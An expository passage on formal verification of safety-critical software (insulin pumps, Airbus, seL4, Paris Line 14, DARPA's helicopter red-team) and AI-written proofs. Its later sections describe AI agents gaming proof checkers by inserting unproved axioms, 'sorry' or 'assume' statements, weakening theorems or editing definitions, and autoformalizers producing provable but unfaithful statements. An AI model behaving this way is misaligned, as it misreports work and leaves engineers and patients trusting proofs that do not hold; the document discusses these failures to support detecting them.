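In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) started with the statement "if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 45", which is true because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. They changed the 45 to 51 and gave the false statement to Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is impossible and the false statement becomes a theorem. When the statement had the correct 45, Kimina had let x be any real number.

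The same thing could happen on a pump because of a mix-up in units. Suppose the specification requires the pump to stop within five minutes whenever glucose is below 3.9, which is in millimoles per litre, but the program stores glucose in milligrams per decilitre, where the threshold should be 70. Glucose sensors typically don't report values below about 40, so the condition never occurs and a pump that never stops satisfies the specification.

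*FaithformBench* contains 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning, each paired with a deliberately spoiled version. A faithful translation of a spoiled step should be false. All four specialised translators often produced a provable statement instead, and the ones that handled correct steps best did this most. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialised systems do this because their training rewarded correct Lean proofs. This is dangerous in safety work, because when an engineer writes a requirement that the pump can't meet, the proof needs to fail.

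An AI agent might slip an unproved axiom into a Verus proof as an "assume" statement, which makes the tool accept a claim without checking it. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes AI-assisted proofs in which such statements hid weakened specifications while Verus still reported success.

### Ways to catch a bad specification

Vacuity is the easiest fault to check for. A tool can try to prove that the conditions are impossible, or search for one realistic case that meets them. Either check would expose the mix-up in units if it included the sensor's range. Both would miss the specification that allowed [9], because it is too weak but not vacuous.

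Seeded faults can expose weak specifications. An engineer could change the dose cap from the first section so that the pump delivers whatever the dosing algorithm requests, then run the proof again. If it still succeeds, the specification isn't limiting the dose. This method finds only weaknesses that the chosen faults touch. Cornish and colleagues point out that a useless translator would get a perfect score on their benchmark by turning every true statement into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1.

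Engineers can also use a tool to generate behaviour that the formula permits, and look for anything they would not accept. Few power engineers would overlook a frequency that touches 49.5 Hz once a minute, even if they had missed the problem in the formula. Agarwal and colleagues took many of their wrong answers from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3 Codex passed the tests on 77% of problems when they covered only valid inputs and correct outputs, but on only 58% when invalid inputs and wrong outputs were added. A similar search on a simulated 737 MAX could have found the repeated trimming if someone had included a stuck sensor among the possible failures.

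It helps if the specification can run as a program. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to make this possible, and STL formulas already work on recorded signals. A grid operator could run the frequency requirement over ten years of data to check whether it flags the incidents engineers remember and little else. But passing such tests is limited evidence that a specification is correct. In *VerusEval*, only 63.2% of the accepted specifications that passed every example were provably equivalent to the reference.

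The remaining check on a specification is review by someone other than its author. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 out of 191. A second model may add little, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation*, Gemini also approved 98.7% of what GPT-5.2 approved. Human reviewers disagree with each other and are slow. In the same study, pairs of human reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of a random sample, and three of them gave one flawed translation 10, 5 and 2 out of ten. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four experts took about eight person-months to mark up another set of translations.

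Those reviewers were judging mathematics, where the intended meaning is mostly settled. A doctor reviewing the glucose formula would also have to judge whether 30 minutes is the right limit, and probably can't read temporal logic. It makes sense to run the automatic checks first, then show the doctor example glucose traces that satisfy or violate the formula.

### Who decides when requirements conflict

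Even a faithful formula contains numbers that somebody had to choose. An infusion pump cap low enough for the patient with failing kidneys could leave the other patient untreated. If the pump cannot measure how quickly a patient clears the drug, no proof can determine which risk to accept.

A technical setting can obscure this choice. Suppose a controller tries to keep glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L with the largest possible STL margin. It will aim for the midpoint, 6.95, because the formula treats one unit too low and one unit too high as equally bad, but low glucose is the more urgent danger. If the designers divide the margin on the low side by three to make the controller more cautious about lows, the target moves to about 8.5. The patient will have fewer lows, but years at a higher average can damage the eyes and kidneys.

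For medical devices, the international risk management standard, ISO 14971, makes the manufacturer's management responsible for the policy on acceptable risk, and regulators then weigh the device's benefits against its risks. In Britain, the grid operator proposes how far to guard against drops in frequency, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, approves the policy. Customers all share one frequency and pay for its protection through their bills, but patients don't have to share a setting. Someone who lives alone and fears passing out at night may want more protection from low blood sugar than someone whose eyesight is already failing, so fixing the weight given to lows and highs at the factory would be wrong for at least one of them.

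## Proving that conventional code is correct

Once people have agreed on a specification, programmers have to show that the code meets it. The infusion pump's rate cap, u ≤ U, is small enough to prove by hand, and one line of code enforces it:

u := min(max(r, 0), U)

Here r is the rate the dosing algorithm requests and u is the rate the motor receives. The inner part raises a negative request to zero, and the outer part lowers any request above U to U.

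### Working backwards from the result

In deductive proof, a programmer attaches two conditions to the code. The precondition must hold before the code runs, and the postcondition must hold afterwards. For the cap, the postcondition is 0 ≤ u ≤ U. A tool replaces u in that condition with the expression that the line assigns to it, which gives:

0 ≤ min(max(r, 0), U) ≤ U

The right-hand part is always true, because the smaller of two numbers cannot exceed either of them. The left-hand part is true if both numbers, max(r, 0) and U, are at least zero. The first always is, so the line's only precondition is U ≥ 0. The proof covers every possible request, but the code that sets the cap must ensure that U is not negative. If a nurse could enter a cap of −5, the line would send −5 to the motor.

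This postcondition is also weak, because a program that always set u to zero would satisfy it while giving the patient no drug. Adding "if 0 ≤ r ≤ U, then u = r" rules that program out.

The calculation treats r as an ordinary number, which it may not be. Many programmers would write the cap as two tests, setting r to zero if it is below zero and to U if it is above U. Computers' floating-point arithmetic includes a special value, "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Every "below" or "above" comparison with this value is false, so neither test would change it and it would reach the motor. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues warn in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, an account of practice at Airbus, that undefined behaviour elsewhere in a program can invalidate a proof of this kind. They want other tools to rule out such behaviour first.

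### Running the code on ranges

Abstract interpretation can do that without anyone writing a postcondition. The tool runs the program on ranges of values instead of single values. Suppose U is 20 and r is a 16-bit whole number, which lies between −32,768 and 32,767. The larger of r and 0 then lies between 0 and 32,767, and the smaller of that result and 20 lies between 0 and 20, so one pass over the line covers all 65,536 requests.

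Tracking only ranges can cause false alarms. Suppose the program next computes the unused part of the cap, w = U − u, and later adds u and w. The sum is always 20. The tool has recorded only that u and w each lie between 0 and 20, so it reports that the sum could reach 40. If the program stores the sum in a variable that can hold at most 31, the tool warns of an overflow that can never happen. Better tools also track relations between variables, such as u + w = 20, but this takes more time and memory.

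### Exploring every state

Model checking suits problems that depend on the order of events. Suppose the pump must never run with its door open. To start the motor, the software first checks that the door is closed, then switches the motor on. If the door opens while the motor is running, the software switches the motor off. The motor can be off, ready (the software has checked the door) or on, and the door can be open or closed, which makes six states.

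Starting with the motor off and the door closed, the model checker follows every possible event from every state it reaches. It finds that three events can lead to the forbidden state: the software checks the door, someone opens it, and the software starts the motor. The Therac-25 failed in much the same way in Tyler, when an operator made an edit at the wrong moment. If opening the door also cancels the completed check, the pump can reach only four of the six states, none of them forbidden. This proves that the pump can't reach the forbidden state however long it runs, provided the real door switch cancels the check as promptly as the one in the model.

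The number of states limits the method. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, and adding a single 32-bit variable multiplies that number by about four billion. Engineers often check a simplified model of the code instead, and then have to show that the code matches it.

### From a simple model to real code

Refinement connects the code to a model. For the hourly dose limit from the first section, a simple model keeps a list of the last twelve doses and adds them up at every step. Faster code might keep a running total, adding each new dose and subtracting the one that drops out of the hour. The proof starts from the relation that the running total equals the sum of the list. If the relation holds before a step, the code's behavior in that step must be something the model allows, and the relation must still hold afterwards. Code that doesn't subtract the old dose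 fails this test. Once the proof is complete, the hourly limit holds for the code because it holds for the model.

A model can also leave choices open. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) specified their kernel in layers. The top layer allows the scheduler to run any program that is ready. The middle layer sets a rule based on priority and turns, and adds queues for finding the next program quickly. The C code sets how the data is laid out in memory. Klein and colleagues proved that each layer refines the one above, so they could do later reasoning on the top layer, which is a third of the size of the C code.

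### Aircraft

Airbus has used proof in certified aircraft software since the early 2000s. Its designers write detailed requirements for each C function, and testers traditionally ran each function to check that it met them. In 2002 Airbus began replacing some of these tests with "unit proof", in which a tool proves that a function meets its contract. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris describe the change for a critical A380 application in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*.

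*Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, reproduces a contract from a real driver that shows how detailed the requirements are. The contract is for a function that reports on a data transfer. The function must return "busy" if one hardware bit is set, "error" if the transfer has stopped and another bit is set, and "OK" otherwise. It must also read the hardware register exactly once, because the register could change between readings.

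Unit proof often misses errors where a programmer misunderstood what a called function does, because the tool proves each function with stand-ins in place of the functions it calls. In 2009 Souyris and colleagues knew of no affordable way to prove a whole avionics program against its high-level requirements.

Airbus checks whole programs with Astrée, an abstract interpreter that looks for run-time errors such as division by zero, numbers too large for their variables and reads beyond the end of an array. It can analyse 500,000 lines quickly enough for an industrial project. Its developers specialised it for control programs that Airbus generates from diagrams, and on those it raises almost no false alarms. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, insist on reducing false alarms to zero, since engineers have to examine every alarm in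 case it is real. A clean result means that the program will not fail in any of these ways, but not that it will do what it was designed to do, such as make the aircraft climb when the pilot pulls back on the stick.

By 2018 verification made up about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software, according to Brahmi and colleagues, and Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by three quarters. On one small but real example, unit proof could handle about 90% of the code, and about 90% of the proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied the loop invariants. Airbus was introducing the new process on two medium-sized projects and expected a 50% productivity gain, short of its target. Brahmi and colleagues still considered completely formal development impractical for most avionics software.

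### A driverless metro

Line 14 of the Paris Metro has run without drivers since 1998. Its developers used the B method, in which engineers write an abstract model and refine it step by step, proving each step correct, until a generator can turn it into code. They wrote about 110,000 lines of B, from which they generated 86,000 lines of Ada code.

*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, reports how much work the proofs took. The refinement steps produced 27,800 statements to prove. Software proved all but 8.1% of them automatically, and people spent 7.1 person-months on the rest, a rate of about 15 statements per working day. The developers proved only the functions that mattered for safety.

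*Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* quotes a report that nobody had noted a malfunction since Line 14 opened. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) adds that the software still controls the line after its latest extension. CLEARSY supplies the main tool for the B method, so it has an interest in reporting success, but a serious failure would have been hard to hide. *Ligne 14 Heritage*, from the metro's operator RATP, reports that the line is nearly 30 kilometres long and has carried more than a billion passengers.

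Proofs about train control also depend on data about the track, such as which section leads to which. When Siemens used the B method for a metro in San Juan, the proof relied on about 300 assumptions about this data. The standard prover ran out of memory on about 80 of them, so engineers checked those by hand. The developers of ProB, a model checker for B, later checked the whole set in about 17 minutes and found the same faults that had taken people about a month to find. Engineers have to repeat the check whenever the track changes. A proof about a power grid would need similar checks of its network data, and grids change far more often than metros.

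### A compiler and a kernel

Processors run machine code, which a compiler produces from languages such as C or Ada, and a faulty compiler can turn a proved program into a dangerous one. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, comes with a proof that if the source program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the machine code does only what the source allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. CompCert is now a commercial product, and by 2018 Airbus was moving it into projects at the most critical software level.

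The seL4 kernel, at 8,700 lines of C, took much more work. Klein and colleagues spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing it, and roughly 20 proving it correct. About nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into proofs specific to seL4. The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only six person-years.

Most of the work went into invariants. The proof has more than 150 of them, and every kernel operation has to preserve all of them. To keep this manageable, Klein and colleagues designed the kernel with the proof in mind. It ran on a single processor, with interrupts switched off except at a few chosen points. The programmers avoided several ordinary features of C, including jumps with "goto" and calls through function pointers.

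Using the kernel in student projects and adapting it to another processor had revealed 16 defects, and proving the C code correct revealed another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but a large number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt hardware returned 255 to mean "no interrupt", but one part of the code checked for zero.

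Researchers later extended the proof to the kernel's machine code on one family of ARM processors, so the proof no longer depended on the compiler being correct. They also proved that a program running on seL4 cannot change or read another program's data without permission. The guarantee about reading does not cover what a program can learn from timing, such as how long another program keeps the processor busy.

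### Attack teams against a helicopter

Keeping programs apart turned out to be valuable even when most of them were unverified. The US military research agency DARPA tested the idea in a programme called HACMS, using a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*).

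DARPA also hired professional attackers, who broke into the helicopter's original software within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

Its mission computer, which communicated with the ground and managed the camera, ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives a simplified account of how it was rebuilt. The engineers first put the whole system, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. That added no security, but it let them split the software into compartments that could exchange only the messages the design allowed. They then rewrote the critical compartments, such as encryption and communications, in a language that rules out memory errors.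 The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, and the engineers assumed attackers would get into it.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while attackers tried to take it over. The attackers had the source code and the design documents, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's compartment. A second attack came from a USB stick. The attackers disabled some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls. In their final assessment, the attackers found no exploitable weakness in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that the quadcopter later withstood attacks at DEF CON, a hackers' conference.

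A failed attack is a kind of test, so it is weaker evidence than a proof, though these attackers had every advantage. The guarantee also did not establish that the whole helicopter was safe, and nobody proved that it flew well. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system that had no proof, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer shielded it. The engineers also excluded radio jamming from the guarantee and treated any command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one to crash.

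The design would suit a pump that connects to a phone, or a control room that receives weather forecasts. Either connection could have its own compartment, like the camera. But Klein and colleagues note that an attacker inside the camera could still send false data through the permitted channel, so the receiving program has to check the data. An insulin pump could reject a glucose reading of 900, but a false reading of 12 would look normal and could lead to an overdose.

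### Where verified software still failed

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. They found wrong-code errors in CompCert too, in the then-unproved part that translated C into the compiler's internal language. For programs with very large stack frames, CompCert also produced instructions containing numbers too big for the processor's format, a limit that the model of the processor had left out. Leroy responded by extending the proof to more of the translation. Yang's team says it then tested the development version for six years of processor time without finding a wrong-code error. CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they found none.

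Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) got a similar result for distributed systems, in which several computers have to agree. They examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer between the verified code and the operating system, three were in specifications and two were in the supporting tools. One server could lose data if it crashed while saving its state. One tool reported that a proof had succeeded when the solver behind it had crashed. The team found no errors in the verified protocols, the part programmers usually find hardest.

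The February 2026 dispute was about cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, mainly libcrux. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticized Cryspen's advertised promise of "the highest level of assurance" and reported several vulnerabilities. One was a counter that could return to zero and reuse a number that must never repeat, which can let an attacker forge messages. An earlier bug had made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt real messages.

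A week later, Cryspen's chief scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that the recent bugs were in unverified parts, that one was his own mistake, and that the company was making its documentation more precise. He added that libcrux was young and not yet fully verified. He also described HACL*, an older library of 135,000 lines whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. In nine years, its developers had twice found errors in its specifications, but users had more often found errors in about 1,800 lines of unverified support code.

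Symbolic Software replied the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as "CE Labs". It described three errors in material Cryspen had listed as verified, including the two specification errors mentioned in the first section. One specification rounded with the wrong constant when expanding compressed numbers, so at one setting it turned 0 into 832. The other left out a mathematical transform. The third error was in a proof, which included the false supporting statement that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one bit.

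In the first two cases the program was right and the specification was wrong, so a completed proof should have failed and exposed the mismatch. But nobody had run those proofs to the end. To save time, the build system skipped slow parts by default and accepted their statements unchecked, while a status file marked them as verified. Cryspen is right that the failures users suffered came mostly from unverified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the critic's own paper, places nine of thirteen vulnerabilities there, and *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (Symbolic Software, 2026) later raised the total to sixteen. Symbolic Software is also right that users could not tell from the documentation which proofs anyone had checked. A hospital buying a pump would be in the same position. An easy remedy is to make the build fail if it skips a proof.

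### When the hardware misbehaves

All these proofs assume that the processor carries out each instruction correctly and that memory returns what the program stored. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where several people went to hospital. Four weeks later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on, and recalled about 6,000 aircraft of the A320 family. Most needed only an earlier version of the software in one flight-control computer, but some older ones needed new hardware.

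The same thing could happen to the pump's cap. Suppose the line sets u to 20, stored as binary 0010100, and a particle then flips the first digit. The value becomes 1010100, or 84, which is more than four times the cap. The proof is still valid because it describes a machine in which this cannot happen.

Engineers can put such faults into the model. The program could store three copies of u and use the middle value, which is still 20 if radiation corrupts any one copy. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that no two copies go wrong before the program next refreshes them, and physicists can estimate how often that assumption would fail. A software change was enough for most of the A320s. Software can therefore compensate for unreliable memory, but only if someone lists corrupted data among the hazards.

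### How far the record carries over

The proofs for the largest programs cover the least. Astrée can analyze half a million lines because it checks only for faults that would be errors in any program. The proof of seL4 covers everything the kernel does, but the kernel is tiny. The Line 14 software falls between the two, with tens of thousands of lines and proofs of only its safety functions.

Design also greatly affects how much labour a proof takes. Per line of code, the proofs specific to seL4 took roughly 200 times as much labour as the manual proofs for Line 14. Part of this gap exists because the Line 14 figure leaves out the work of writing the models. But Line 14's engineers also wrote those models to be easy to prove and generated the code from them, whereas seL4's programmers wrote fast C by hand, which required proofs about pointers.

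The published successes are a biased sample, since teams rarely write about proofs they abandoned. Klein and colleagues mention one, a 1970s attempt at the University of California, Los Angeles, to verify a secure version of Unix. After five person-years, the team had completed 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs. The best evidence comes from outsiders with a reason to find faults, such as Yang's team, Fonseca's team and DARPA's attackers. They rarely found faults in what the proofs covered, but they found many just outside it. That is a good reason to concentrate a new controller's testing on the unverified code around the verified part.

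An insulin pump's safety core could look a lot like the programs in this record. It might be a few thousand lines on one processor, with requirements that seldom change, and specialists could design it for proof from the start. Grid dispatch software is harder to verify because it runs on many computers at once, and proofs about parallel programs are much harder. It also changes whenever a generator, a line or a market rule does. One late change to seL4 affected less than 5% of the code, but redoing the proof took about a person-year because the change broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. If AI systems redesign a grid controller every month, the proofs will have to be redone monthly, which no team of human specialists has managed.

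## When AI writes both the code and the proof

Redoing a proof every month is realistic only if nobody has to write it by hand. In most of the 2026 projects, a language model drafts the proof, and often the code as well. A proof assistant checks the draft and, if it fails, sends the error messages back to the model for another attempt.

### The loop on a small example

Suppose people have settled on the theorem for the hourly dose limit from the first section: for every sequence of nonnegative requests, any twelve consecutive doses add up to at most L. A language model must then write code that satisfies the theorem and a proof that it does.

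The model's first draft makes a counting error. Before each new dose u, the code adds up the previous ten doses instead of eleven. When the model tries to prove that the limit still holds after the new dose, the checker reports that one statement remains unproved:

A + u + d ≤ L

Here A is the total the code calculated and d is the dose it left out. The code ensures only that A + u is at most L, so the proof fails. The pump could deliver L units at once, nothing for the next ten steps, and then L units again, for a total of 2L within an hour. The model uses the leftover d to find the mistake and corrects the code.

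In the second draft the code is right, but the proof includes a false step, that dropping the oldest dose always lowers the total. The total stays the same if that dose was zero. The checker rejects the step, the model replaces "lowers" with "does not raise", and the third draft passes. A rejection does not show whether the code or the proof is wrong, so many systems also search for counterexamples like the double dose above.

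The two failed drafts did no harm because the checker's result depends only on the theorem and the proof, not on who wrote them or how many attempts came before.

With human review, the risk of approving a bad proof grows with the number of attempts. If a reviewer wrongly approves one bad proof in a thousand, then after about 700 bad drafts it is more likely than not that one has been approved. A loop that runs until a proof passes an automated checker can likewise stop at a false proof that the checker wrongly accepts. The method is therefore safe only if the model cannot change the theorem and the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof.

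### How much the error messages matter

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three controllers. In their Forge system, a language model writes a controller in Java. Other programs extract a formal description from the Java code and pass it to three verifiers. Dafny checks each function against its contract, FDR4 explores the behaviour of the whole controller, and Isabelle proves, among other things, that the controller cannot get stuck. Forge turns each failure into an instruction for the next draft.

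Wei and colleagues ran Forge five times on each of three controllers. One steers a small ground robot away from obstacles, one overrides the operator of an underwater vehicle when a collision threatens, and one guides a robot that looks for gas leaks. The programs are short, roughly 220 to 620 lines. All 15 runs ended with code that passed every verifier, while none of 30 single attempts did. When the loop returned compiler errors but not the verifiers' messages, every run still failed verification, so the improvement came from those messages rather than the extra attempts.

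Forge works only on a restricted form of Java, chosen to make the extraction reliable. The proofs are about the extracted description, so relying on them also means trusting the extraction programs. Wei and colleagues see it as an advantage that developers never have to read the formal models. This makes the system easier to adopt, but it also removes a chance to notice that a formula doesn't express the intended requirement. The verification then also depends on the plain-language requirements, which the researchers wrote themselves, between 23 and 81 for each controller.

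### Ordinary libraries that never crash

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that, in an early trial, Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert as its "project manager". Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries by October 2026.

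The libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes a string of bytes to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

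Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them. They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, more than 30 per instruction. It also reports that the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

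Airbus gets a similar guarantee from Astrée for control programs that suit the tool, whereas Claude worked on ordinary libraries that nobody had designed for proof. The theorems cover only a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers use other processors, so most people run these libraries as different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. A theorem also doesn't establish that the library gives the right answer, unless the original test checked it. Anthropic is publishing many of the finished proofs, along with the specifications of the programs it could not prove.

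### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind chose a harder kind of property to prove. The messaging app Signal protects conversations with a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on secret keys and replacing them as messages go back and forth. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved that the compiled code of Signal's own library provides the protocol's security guarantees. These include that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft.

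An agent working with human guidance wrote the specification. Other agents then wrote the proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The result was about 6.5 million lines of Lean, resting on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines contain the specifications and a model of how 64-bit ARM processors execute instructions. (Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, give a lower figure, "over three million lines".)

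EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the limits of the verification. The agents verified a small command-line program that uses Signal's library to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. They did not verify the whole library or key generation. If a phone picked keys that an attacker could guess, the attacker could read the messages and the theorems would still be true. The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. Most cover attackers with ordinary computers, while a separate proof in a more abstract model covers the secrecy of the opening handshake against a future quantum computer.

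The DeepMind team also tested its specification by putting two old bugs back into the code. The agents proved that each bug violated one of the theorems. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the faulty versions secure, which could have been bad luck.

### Compression, and the choice of level

The compression library from the first section, lean-zip, shows how much depends on the choice of theorem. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, describes in slides how a general-purpose AI model made it by translating the C library zlib into Lean. Its main theorem is that for any data under one gigabyte, at any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. kirancodes quotes the full theorem, which is only four lines long.

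Most users want a compression program to make files smaller, but the theorem doesn't require that. A program would satisfy it even if it left every file as large as before or produced files that no other program could open. Claude's proof about the version of zlib in the Linux kernel covers the second problem because, according to OpenNET, it shows that the code follows RFC 1950, the published description of the format.

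Anthropic and DeepMind both worked on machine code, so their proofs don't rely on the compiler or the programming language being correct. The security company Zellic did the same for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers a Linux program's entire run, including the standard C library. AI models did much of the work under expert guidance. Another researcher, writing for zkSecurity, has agents write RISC-V assembly code and prove it correct in Lean, so no compiler is involved. With either method, an insulin pump's maker could verify the exact file that it loads onto the pump.

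Microsoft verifies source code instead. Its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean, where people and AI agents prove that the programs implement published cryptographic standards. Source code is easier to read, and the same source can serve several processors. According to Lean's June 2026 slides, the proofs also adapt when engineers rewrite code for new hardware. The slides quote Son Ho, from the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." If that holds for other software, frequent updates would no longer rule out proving it correct.

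Some AI-written proofs are about a description of the program rather than its code. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's programs in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but the proofs do not show that the program is correct, because they were about the AI model's description of it.

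### What machine proof costs

Both large projects took about a month, but their cost could have been small or enormous depending on how many agents worked at once. Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of a word. If a line of proof averages 15 tokens and a million tokens cost $25, writing out 180 million lines would cost roughly $68,000. Most of the expense comes from rejected drafts and rereading earlier work. If these multiplied the cost by a hundred, the total would be about $6.8 million, or $28,000 for each of the 239 entry points, which is still much less than a year's pay for a specialist.

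Smaller proofs also take less work now. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof that any transaction its blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company now thinks that AI agents could do more than 95% of the work, though that figure is not a measurement.

Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project to measure how much labor can be saved in verifying about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, which encrypts network connections, including some to industrial control systems. Galois is using established Rocq tools, and its partner, Math, Inc., is attempting the same task in Lean. They hope to reduce person-years of work to days or weeks, and have promised either a finished proof or a detailed account of what stopped them. In August 2026, Galois still presented this as a plan and reported no result.

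Someone also has to check the finished work. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician recalls trying to check 13 million lines that Anthropic had generated for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A regulator could easily afford such a machine, but human reading is harder to speed up. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need more than six weeks to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs, which is longer than the agents spent on the whole project.

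### Passing the check without proving the right thing

An agent that gets credit for accepted proofs can earn it without proving what people wanted. The simplest way is to assume the answer. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for any missing proof, and Lean gives a warning but continues. An agent can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof.

Both are easy to find, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and "sorry" appears in the list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, so any other axiom needs an explanation. Tegmark shows a tool that displays every "sorry", "admit" and axiom in a whole project, with the reason for each. Such a display would have shown Cryspen's users the skipped proofs.

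That list does not include assumptions written into the theorem. Suppose an agent adds a condition to the hourly dose limit so that it reads "if no request exceeds L/12, then any twelve consecutive doses add up to at most L". Code that delivers every request unchanged satisfies this, and the proof needs no extra axioms. But the limit no longer applies when the dosing algorithm requests too much, which is the case it was meant for.

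A formally proved theorem can also be narrower than the claim in the document that comes with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed so. Checking helps when it covers the main result. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code.

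A theorem's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same. For example, the dose limit uses a function that adds up doses. If an agent edits that function to leave out the large doses given at meals, the same theorem protects the patient much less. A gatekeeper therefore has to protect the definitions as well as the theorem.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking an AI agent's proof. People keep the approved theorem and its definitions where the agent cannot change them, and comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly that theorem using only permitted axioms. Lean proofs can contain programs that run during checking, so careful reviewers also check them on an isolated computer. The mathematician who examined the Fermat proof did this in case the code deleted files.

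It also helps if the theorem comes from something that existed before the agent started. Anthropic used tests that people had already written. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a similar method for translating programs from Rocq into Lean. A tool derives the conditions any correct translation must satisfy from the original program, and the AI model has to prove that its translation meets them. Similarly, a pump maker updating its software to run faster could require a proof that the old and new versions always give the same dose. The new version would also keep the old one's dosing mistakes, so this method suits maintenance better than new designs.

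Someone still has to read the theorem, which can take a long time. According to Xena, the statement of one famous result about finite groups, which an AI system has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The mathematician had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. That is reasonable in mathematics, where a wrong definition would probably make a famous theorem false, but it does not work for software, because it is easier to prove that a program meets a specification that requires too little.

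### When the checker is wrong

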